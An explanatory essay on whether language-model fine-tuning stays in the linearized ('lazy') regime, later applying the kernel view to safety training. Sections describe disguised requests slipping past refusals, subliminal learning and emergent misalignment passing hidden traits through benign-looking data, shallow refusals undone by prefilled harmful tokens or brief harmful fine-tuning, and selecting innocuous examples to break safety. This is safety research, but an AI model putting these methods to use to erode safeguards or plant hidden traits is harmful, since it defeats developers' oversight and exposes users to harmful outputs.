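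Linearized fine-tuning has spread to language models. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes using it to represent tasks as vectors and compare them. But linearizing is a choice about how to train, so its use isn't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is lazy.

### How one update spreads to other responses

Instead of comparing the start and end of fine-tuning, researchers can follow single steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for this. If the model takes one step on prompt x, its log-probabilities for the next token on another prompt x′ change by approximately

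−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G(x) is the error on the training prompt, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. K is the empirical NTK, now a matrix, and determines how the correction on the training prompt changes the raw outputs on the other prompt. A(x′) converts those changes into changes in log-probabilities, which depend on one another because the probabilities must sum to 1. The calculation is more complicated for a whole response because each token depends on the ones before it.

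A gradient step can have surprising side effects even without any feature learning. One is the squeezing effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the third is rejected. If we ignore the preferred response, gradient descent lowers the rejected token's raw output and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. With a step of size 1, the raw outputs change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses about half its probability, although the training data did not penalize it.

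*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from its own sampled responses. A fixed kernel would then not be enough to predict the whole run, as with the CoinRun agents.

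The formula, like the one-step rule in the first section, holds in both the lazy and rich regimes, so its accurate predictions of single steps are not evidence that fine-tuning is lazy.

### Low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it. The addition is a product BA of two thin matrices, so its rank (the number of independent directions it can act along) is at most a small number k. B starts random and A starts at zero.

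Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel when k is large enough. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient for A is a random projection of the gradient for W, which roughly preserves inner products, as in TRAK. So if full fine-tuning by gradient descent is lazy, LoRA should also be lazy and learn much the same function. The theorem doesn't imply that LoRA is always lazy.

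A model with one input x shows this. Its output is (w + ba)x, where w stays frozen, b starts at 1 and a starts at 0. If fine-tuning has to change the slope by c, gradient flow multiplies the kernel by √(1 + 4c²). The kernel grows by 2% for c = 0.1 and 20-fold for c = 10, although the addition ba has rank one in both cases.

In some models, feature learning typically produces a low-rank change. In the grokking example of Kumar and colleagues, the neurons learned to point along a single direction β. Adding some multiple of β to each neuron's weights is a rank-one change to the weight matrix, and it gives the network the feature it lacked.

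### How few weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the figure was 6–15%. When they repeated two reinforcement learning runs and trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs.

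Some of this sparsity comes from rounding, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that reinforcement learning barely changes a model. Language models usually compute with a number format called BF16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured single training steps in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% had the same BF16 value after the step.

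At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the change is visible after rounding, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small movements add up. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they reject the explanation that most weights have zero gradients. They think rounding exaggerates a real tendency of reinforcement learning to concentrate its larger changes in certain parts of the model.

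Even an exact count of changed weights would not measure laziness. Training can change every weight slightly in the earlier lazy network with 10,000 neurons, and changing a single weight can be enough to leave the lazy regime. For example, suppose only b is trained in the function ReLU(x − b), starting from b = 0.9, until the output at x = 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This moves b to 0.1. The linearized model predicts the new output exactly. But at x = 0.5 it predicts no change, because the neuron was off before training and the gradient was zero, while the actual output rises from 0 to 0.4.

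The number of changed weights also depends on the coordinates we use for them. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a change of (1, 0) to two weights becomes (0.71, 0.71), so one changed weight becomes two. The rotation doesn't change the kernel, because it preserves inner products.

The rank of the change isn't a reliable guide either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Yet Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at rank one. If both findings are correct, much of the update is unnecessary for the improvement.

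What the model trains on is more relevant to laziness. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when the examples were the model's own filtered responses. DPO left only about 7% unchanged when its data differed from what the model would normally write. This agrees with the example of y = 1.1x and y = 5x, in which the nearby target required a smaller change. But this is evidence about the size of the change, not its linearity.

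### Long reinforcement learning runs

Findings from short runs may not apply to longer ones. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point. Three of them, trained on mathematics or code, kept 46–54% of their weights unchanged. The other two came from a project that trained for over 3,000 steps on a broader mixture of tasks, and they kept only 36–38% unchanged. Either the longer training or the different data, or both, could explain the gap.

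Measurements within single runs are better evidence of how training length affects the share of weights left unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this share fall during one run and level off at around 80%. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the unchanged share falls gradually in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy fluctuates. It interprets the fluctuations as a sign that reinforcement learning explores various shortcuts.

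Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the strongest directions of the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning did. This makes it more plausible that pretrained features survive. But it is still unknown whether long reinforcement learning on large models is lazy, because none of these measurements tests whether a linearized model would have behaved the same way, and small interactions between weights have more time to build up over a long run.

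### Reusing features without being lazy

Fine-tuning can leave the lazy regime without building anything new. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, show this for diagonal linear networks, which the section on unintended goals used for the coin and the exit. They assume that pretraining starts from tiny weights, and that the output weights are reset to a small value γ before fine-tuning. Among all the solutions that fit the new task, gradient flow then finds the one with the lowest value of

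Σ s q(2β/s), where s = |β_pre| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The sum runs over the input features, β_pre is a feature's coefficient after pretraining, and β is its coefficient after fine-tuning. When β is much smaller than s, each term is close to β²/s. Features from pretraining then add little to the sum, and the network spreads its prediction over them as a lazy network would. When β is much larger than s, each term is closer to the absolute value of β, which favours relying on few features.

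Suppose pretraining used features A and B but not C, and γ² is 0.000001. The only fine-tuning example has A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 1, with a target of 1, so either A or C could fit it equally well.

| Coefficients of A and B after pretraining | A after fine-tuning | B after fine-tuning | C after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0 (no pretraining) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

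In the first row, fine-tuning is lazy and the network uses both pretrained features, A and B. In the third, fine-tuning is rich and the network treats A and C alike. The second row shows what Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. The network drops most of B, and it does not use C because pretraining did not use it. The weights for A have to grow a lot, so a linearization would fail, but the network still relies only on a feature from pretraining.

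By this formula, shrinking the pretrained weights before fine-tuning can move a network from the first row to the second. Lippl and Lindsey found that rescaling the weights improved the accuracy of ResNets, which then relied on a smaller part of their pretrained representation. Vision transformers already showed signs of nested feature selection, and rescaling didn't help them. Language models might behave similarly, since they are also transformers, but these experiments used only images.

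Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, let the richness of pretraining and of fine-tuning vary separately. Their simplest case is a wide linear network that learns one direction in pretraining and then trains lazily on a second task. With unlimited pretraining data, pretraining strengthens the kernel along the direction it learned by an amount χ, which increases with richness. If there are ν fine-tuning examples per input dimension (with ν below 1), and α measures how well the two tasks' directions agree, we can rewrite their formula for the test loss as

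(1 − ν) × [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

With ν = 0.5, a network without pretraining has a loss of 0.5. With χ = 9, the loss falls to 0.02 if the tasks are identical (α = 1) but only to 0.38 if α = 0.5, and stays at 0.5 if the tasks are unrelated. How well lazy fine-tuning works therefore depends on whether pretraining built the right feature. When pretraining data are scarce, rich pretraining can overfit and make the second task harder to learn. In that case, Lauditi and colleagues find that the second stage often works better if it is rich too.

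In large language models, pretraining also influences which weights fine-tuning changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer's query matrix, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.58 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated the model's weights without changing its function, the extra overlap disappeared. They conclude that the pattern comes from the structure of the pretrained weights. Neither theory above predicts this pattern, because both describe much simpler networks.

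### Measuring a particular run

The most direct test is to apply the weight change from fine-tuning to the linearized pretrained model and compare its outputs with those of the fine-tuned model. This doesn't require computing a full kernel, and according to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, running a linearized network takes only a constant factor more compute than running the original. The weight change should come from the high-precision copy of the weights, because rounding to BF16 removes small changes that may matter together.

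The comparison should include inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, because the example with ReLU(x − b) passes the test at x = 1 but fails at x = 0.5. It should also compare outputs, since two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. For reinforcement learning, this means comparing the probabilities that both models assign to a fixed set of responses, given the same prompts. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether a run that began lazily stayed lazy.

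A second test computes the kernel on a sample of inputs before and after fine-tuning, and compares both its size and its shape. Training a linearized copy of the model from the start instead tests whether lazy training could have produced the same performance.

If a run fails these tests, researchers still need to check the activations to see whether it built new features. They could test whether the pretrained model already had the directions that the fine-tuned model uses, and whether removing those directions has similar effects in both models. In nested feature selection, the linearized model would fail, but all the directions would be old.

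## Predicting what safety training will generalize to

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it on a limited set of examples, but users also send requests that the examples don't cover. If the safety training is lazy, the starting model's kernel, the examples and their targets determine how the model will treat each new request, so developers could in principle calculate this before training. It is still unsettled whether fine-tuning is lazy, but the calculation gives definite predictions to compare with known cases.

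### A disguised request

Suppose a model refuses a request when its score is positive and answers when its score is negative. The training data contain a harmful request with a target of +1 and a harmless one with a target of −1. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the other, perhaps because both ask about household chemicals. A third request, not in the training data, disguises a harmful question as a scene for a novel. Its kernel value is 0.3 with the harmful request and 0.5 with the harmless one. All scores start at zero. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

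If the model trains on the harmful request alone, the disguised request gets a score of 0.3, so the model refuses it. If the model trains on both, the coefficients have to satisfy

a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = −1

so a = 2.5 and b = −2.5. The disguised request then gets 2.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.5, and the model answers it. Developers include harmless examples to stop a model from refusing everything. In this case the harmless example does its job, the model fits both targets perfectly, and the disguise starts to work.

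If the kernel value between the two training requests is s, both coefficients have size 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.9 they are 10 and −10, and the model's output for the disguised request is −2. Training on a harmful and a harmless request that look nearly the same therefore pushes the model's outputs for other requests further from zero, including the outputs that are wrong.

Adding the disguised request to the training data with a target of +1 makes the model refuse it, but the model may still not refuse other disguised requests. A second disguised request might have the same kernel values with the original pair, 0.3 and 0.5. The model then refuses it only if its kernel value with the first disguised request is above 0.5. If that value is 0.8, for example, the second request's score is 0.6.

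### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The lazy account's clearest success is in explaining subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher by training on the teacher's outputs, even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) explains this with a kernel that connects two different sets of outputs.

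The simplest case uses small networks and handwritten digits. The teacher and student start with identical weights. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher trains only on digits, but this changes the hidden layer and therefore the ghost outputs. The student then trains only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's ghost outputs.

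The argument is short if the teacher takes a single step and there is one ghost output. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared starting weights, so the teacher's weights move by d = −η_T g, where η_T is the teacher's learning rate. Let q be the gradient of the ghost output on some noise input. The teacher's ghost output has changed by about q · d, and a student step with learning rate η to close that gap moves the student's weights by η(q · d)q. To first order, this changes the student's loss on the teacher's task by

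g · η(q · d)q = −(η/η_T)(q · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the step either lowers the student's loss on the digits or leaves it unchanged, even though the student was not trained on any digits. Li and colleagues derive the equivalent result for many outputs. They note that Cloud and colleagues' earlier theory also idealized the teacher's training as a single step.

With many noise inputs, the parts of the student's steps that point towards the teacher add up. Suppose the teacher moved by (1, 0) and the ghost gradients on two noise inputs are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The student's steps then point along (0.36, 0.48) and (0.36, −0.48). When these are added, the sideways parts cancel, leaving a step towards the teacher.

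The square appears only because both networks have the same gradients at the start. If the student starts from other random weights, its own gradients g′ and q′ replace two of the factors, and the change in loss depends on (q · d)(g′ · q′), which can be positive or negative. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy on digits, while a student with different starting weights reached 9.52%, about chance. Freezing the output layers lowered accuracy only slightly, to 73.11%, but freezing the hidden layer left the student at 8.37%, the same as an untrained network. So the trait passes through the shared hidden layer, as the kernel account requires.

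The guarantee weakens once the teacher takes many steps, because the square is then only one of three terms. The second comes from changes in the kernel during training, and the third from the teacher's other training examples. Li and colleagues assume, without proof, that the kernel changes slowly and that these two terms are noise that averages out. In their measurements, the student's individual steps pointed only weakly towards lower digit loss, but did so throughout training.

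Another experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A teacher model with a hidden preference for cats generated sequences of numbers, and a student model was trained on them. The student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

Most of this evidence came before the explanation. Li and colleagues set out to explain three known findings, including the need for a shared starting point and the advantage of noise over real images. Applying the theory to different kinds of prompts in a language model was closer to a prediction. They argue that unconstrained inputs should overlap with more of the kernel and so transfer more. Medical questions did transfer least (34.3%), but random gibberish (63.1%) transferred less than random numbers (90.8%), although gibberish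 seems at least as unconstrained. The experiment counted answers and did not measure the kernel, so we can't tell from it where the explanation went wrong.

Another finding fits the formula better. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and Nayak, 2026) studied students that inherit a teacher's misalignment through apparently benign data. With the teacher fixed, the data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined which domains and tasks the misalignment affected most. In the formula, d comes from the teacher and the data enter only through q, so changing the data should change how far the student moves along d but not d itself.

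### Broad harm from narrow training

Unlike the training data in subliminal learning, which look unrelated to the trait, the data in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, but only in one narrow way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient*, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not.

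A kernel can produce this kind of spread even if each training example has little effect outside its domain. Suppose there are 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.2 with every other example. Half of that 0.2 comes from a component specific to code, and half from a component that all harmful responses share. An unrelated question shares only the second component, so its kernel value with each example is 0.1.

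Training on one example with a target of 1 raises the unrelated score by 0.1. Training on all 6,000 gives each example a coefficient of 1/(1 + 5,999 × 0.2), or about 0.00083, and raises the unrelated score to 6,000 × 0.1 × 0.00083 = 0.5. The components that the examples share add up, while those peculiar to each example contribute very little. Secure code would lack the harmful component. The teaching examples are harder to explain because their code is also insecure, but the kernel compares whole conversations, including the user's request.

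This explanation requires a component of harmfulness that exists before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence for one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, form early in pretraining, and that vectors from early checkpoints still steer the post-trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Reddy and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that models with different narrow fine-tuning converge on a shared linear representation of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues argue that the general solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the training domain. In the lazy account, the general solution would be a pattern with a large eigenvalue, which training can fit with a small change in the weights.

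Reddy and colleagues looked for the overlap directly. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models trained on insecure code, and measured how similar the gradients of those answers were to the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one had the higher similarity 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

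The Qwen figure is unimpressive. More importantly, both figures come from models that were already misaligned, whereas a lazy prediction has to use the kernel from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have created some of the overlap by changing the kernel, which would be feature learning.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on evaluation questions before fine-tuning, then fitted a regression to predict how harmless its answers to each question would be after narrow training. On questions left out of the fit, the activations explained 20–50% of the variation in harmlessness scores. So the original model contains a good deal of information about where the damage will appear. But fitting the regression required scores from models that had already been through the training, so this is not a complete forecast.

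They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations on training and evaluation questions in similar directions. The shifts tended to be more similar for questions whose final-token activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the kernel, which measures gradient similarity between texts, follows the format of the answer more than its content.

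### Sudden changes in small adapters

Lazy training also restricts how a behaviour can develop. The error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially from the first step, so a behaviour can't depend on a feature that takes thousands of steps to grow and then suddenly becomes useful.

The number of harmful answers can still rise suddenly. If the log-odds of a harmful answer rise steadily from −5 to 5 over 100 steps, the probability starts below 1%, is 12% at step 30 and reaches 88% at step 70. Scoring can make the rise even steeper. Researchers commonly ask another language model to rate each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and count the answer as emergently misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different model rates the same answers or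 the thresholds change.

A sudden turn in the weights would be stronger evidence against the lazy account. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported one in 2025 after producing emergent misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. One vector starts random and the other starts at zero. In the linearized version of this training, the random vector would never move, because its gradient is proportional to the other vector's initial value, which is zero. If the random vector turns sharply just as the model becomes misaligned, the two vectors are interacting in a way that the linearization leaves out.

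In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the setup with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice, then alternated between safe and risky advice. The adapter's direction turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn did not match the rise in misalignment. In later phases the direction fluctuated whether the model was getting better or worse. The comparison is loose because they measured the turn in a rank-one adapter but misalignment in a model with much larger adapters. Still, a turn that can't be matched to the behaviour is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour.

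The same experiments show that the data can easily mislead. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice made the model misaligned again.

In most of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, misalignment rose smoothly as the training loss fell. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Lazy training would produce this result, because the schedule doesn't affect where a fully trained linearized network ends up, but so would rich training with one dominant solution. Training a linearized copy of the model on the same bad advice would help distinguish these explanations. If the copy also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, emergent misalignment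 would not need feature learning during fine-tuning.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

The lazy account treats a whole response as one output, but a language model produces one token at a time, and safety training affects some positions much more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. The two gave very different probabilities for the first few tokens of harmful answers and similar probabilities for later tokens.

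Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and these openings account for most of its safety. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the figure to 2.1%. Conversely, when supplied with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful answers to producing them more than half the time.

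Training concentrates on the early tokens because, by the one-step rule, the size of each correction depends on the error. Suppose a pretrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1%, the second 90% given the first, and the third 99% given the first two. The errors are 0.99, 0.10 and 0.01, so the first token accounts for 90% of the total. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the gradients at later positions are small, whatever the form of the safety objective, because a pretrained model tends to continue a text the way it began.

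The rule also explains how quickly an attacker can undo the training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The losses and gradients were by far the largest on the first few tokens, where the model's refusals made a harmful answer least likely.

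None of this shows that safety training is lazy. Calling it "shallow" describes which outputs changed, but whether it is lazy depends on how the weights changed them. The errors are largest at the start of a response in both regimes, and a large change to the first token might involve new features.

The explanation suggests a remedy, which Qi and colleagues tested before anyone had proved the gradient result. They trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which creates large errors at later positions. The effect of safety training then extended further into the response, and the models often resisted attacks better. A newer design, *ShallowDefend* (2026), makes the model assess a request before deciding. The effect of training is then spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the opening words.

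A model with shallow safety training can still represent harm later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations at that marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. Inserting the marker also made the model more likely to refuse. We would expect this if pretraining built the relevant features and safety training connected them to refusals mainly at the start of a response.

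### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Customers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own harmless data. In the refusal example, this can weaken the model's refusals. Suppose the model was trained only on the harmful request, so the harmful, harmless and disguised requests score 1, 0.6 and 0.3. A customer then fine-tunes it to answer the harmless request, whose score has to fall by 1.6, from 0.6 to −1. The harmful request's score falls by 0.6 × 1.6 to 0.04, and the disguised request's score falls by 0.5 × 1.6 to −0.5. The model now barely refuses the openly harmful request and answers the disguised one.

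According to Reddy and colleagues, He and colleagues (2024) used this overlap before fine-tuning to select 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which a human reviewer would be unlikely to flag.

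A common explanation is that a few such examples have gradients that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that these outliers are sufficient to break safety but not necessary, since models lose their safety to a comparable degree without them. This alone doesn't refute the kernel account, because a weak overlap in thousands of examples can add up even if none stands out, as in the insecure-code example.

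*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes the stronger objection that even if the gradients of the fine-tuning data all start orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety, they may not stay orthogonal as the weights move. For example, a model with two weights could have the output u(1 + s) on the customer's task, where u is a task weight and s is a weight that safety depends on. Both start at zero, and any change in s harms safety. The gradient for s is proportional to u, so it starts at zero. The linearized output is just u, so lazy training would never change s.

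In the actual model, u grows, and then s starts to move too. If the task target is 1, gradient flow ends with u = 0.79 and s = 0.27. If the target is 0.1, s reaches only 0.005. Early in training, u grows in proportion to time and s in proportion to time squared. If the harm is proportional to s², it grows as the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves a law of this form for the loss of alignment in its own setting. A gradient check before fine-tuning can therefore be right for a short run but badly wrong for a long one.

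*When Safety Routing Breaks* also finds that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the internal safety representation in place but disrupts the later layers that turn it into a refusal. So fine-tuning can take a model out of the lazy regime and do serious damage without creating or destroying the feature an interpretability researcher would look for.

### Forecasts made before training

For a developer, the useful predictions are those available before a training run. One approach projects the training data onto a direction such as a persona vector. A simplified model shows when this should work. Suppose fine-tuning changes only a vector b that the model adds to its final activations. For each training token, the usual loss moves b towards the output vector of that token and away from the average output vector under the model's own predictions. If v is the direction for some trait, one step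 therefore shifts the trait by

v · Δb = η × (projection of the training text − projection of what the model expected)

where both projections are averages over the training tokens. If the training text averages 0.5 along a direction for flattery and the model's own predictions average 0.4, the shift is proportional to 0.1. Flattering text has no effect on a model that is already just as flattering, so scoring the data without reference to the model would give a misleading forecast.

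*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that doesn't require choosing a trait direction. They average the untrained model's activations over the training data, multiply the average by a constant, and add the result to the activations while the model answers test questions. They tested this on data that looks harmless but creates preferences through subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

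| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The forecast gets the direction right in three cases out of four, which is useful because keyword searches and a language model that read the data found nothing. The predicted sizes are unreliable, and for New York City the forecast is completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over multipliers from 0 to 8 instead of fixing one in advance, so even the accurate figures are not pure forecasts. In one test with Reagan data, a multiplier of 2 raised the preference but a multiplier of 3 produced nonsense, so a linear approximation can't be extended very far in that model.

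Reddy and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of known unsafe responses. They then removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained three models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | Trained on all the data | Filtered by a language model | Filtered by gradients |
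|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Here the scoring came before the training, and the gradient filter did better in all three models while mostly preserving their other abilities. The improvement is moderate, and the attack still often succeeds. The test shows that a fairly crude measure of similarity can identify risky data in advance. It doesn't show that the trained models' own kernels stayed fixed, because the gradients came from a separate model, Qwen 3 0.6B.

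Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to rank examples, not to predict how much each one matters. This restriction is sensible given earlier findings about linearized networks. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard labelled CIFAR-10 photographs according to the eigenfunctions of a network's starting kernel, creating a series of tasks with smaller and smaller eigenvalues. The tasks got harder in roughly that order for both the networks and their linearized versions. The networks also took longer to fit the harder tasks, and their weights moved further.

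The kernel predicted absolute performance badly, erring in both directions. On the task based on the 400th eigenfunction, a ResNet18 reached 64.7% accuracy and its linearized version reached 92.8%. The network's kernel adapted to the training labels so quickly that it overfitted. On another series of tasks, which required separating images with a flat boundary, the networks did much better than their linearizations. The 2026 results follow the same pattern in language models, where similarity measures rank data and indicate directions better than they predict rates.

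A ranking can show which training examples to inspect first, or which of two ways of disguising a dangerous request the safety training covers less well. It can't establish that a model will comply with a dangerous request less than once in a million attempts.

### Linearized fine-tuning as a safeguard

If ordinary fine-tuning is only roughly predictable, developers could fine-tune and use the linearized model instead. Its kernel stays fixed by construction. With squared loss and a small penalty on weight changes, there is exactly one solution, regardless of the order of the examples or the random seed. For the fine-tuning stage, this removes the noise that made attribution so hard to test on CIFAR-10.

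It also lets a developer calculate the exact effect of deleting training data without retraining the model. In the refusal example, removing the harmless request and solving the remaining equation gives the disguised request a score of 0.3 instead of −0.5. But the harmless request now scores 0.6, so the model also refuses that. A developer could compare many such changes to the data and choose between them before releasing the model.

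The drop in performance from linearizing a model depends on the task. In the studies described in the last section, it was small for CLIP on most image tasks, while for RoBERTa it was half a percentage point on one task and 15 points on another. Those models are small and the tasks are simple. A linearized model probably could not learn long reasoning or tool use through fine-tuning, because these may require many parts of the network to adapt to one another.

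Exact attribution has practical limits too. A kernel matrix for a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would have about 880 billion entries per output, so a large model would need compressed gradients, which would make the attribution approximate again. Language models also normally train with cross-entropy, which has no closed-form solution. With the same penalty, the linearized model still has a unique best solution, but finding it after a deletion takes some further optimization.

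The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If a model learned during pretraining how to make a poison, deleting every fine-tuning example about poisons doesn't remove that knowledge. Deleting fine-tuning examples also doesn't remove an unwanted objective that came from pretraining. And knowing the kernel doesn't stop the model from answering a disguised request that nobody has thought of.

Deliberate linearization therefore looks most suitable for narrow components whose errors have serious consequences and whose task is close to what the pretrained model can already do, such as a classifier that decides whether to block a request. In such a component, being able to trace and reverse the effect of every fine-tuning example might justify losing half a percentage point of accuracy.

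## What theory carries over from small models to large ones

Most of the experiments in the last section used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to retrain those many times. The models that people worry about most are far larger. Theory gives one reason to expect small and large models to behave alike. If networks approach a definite limit as they get wider, any two networks close to that limit are also close to each other.

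### Learning rates that transfer

The best-established result of this kind concerns the learning rate. One example is a model that adds up n copies of the two-weight model from the first section and multiplies the sum by 1/n. Each weight's gradient then contains the factor 1/n, so for an input of 1 and a target of 1, a first step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves each weight by 0.001 at n = 100 and by 0.00001 at n = 10,000. With a learning rate of 0.1 × n, the first step moves every weight from 1 to 1.1 at any width, and all the models follow the same learning curve. Someone who finds the best multiple of n for a narrow model can therefore reuse it for a wide one.

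Simon and colleagues describe the general method as setting the learning rate to η₀ × widthᶜ, with the exponent c derived from theory and η₀ found through experiments on small models. They reproduce a test by Yang and colleagues (2022) on transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under maximal-update scaling it stayed nearly constant.

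The theory describes very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why transfer works at practical widths. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the training process converge quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it to later training requires adjusting the weight decay.

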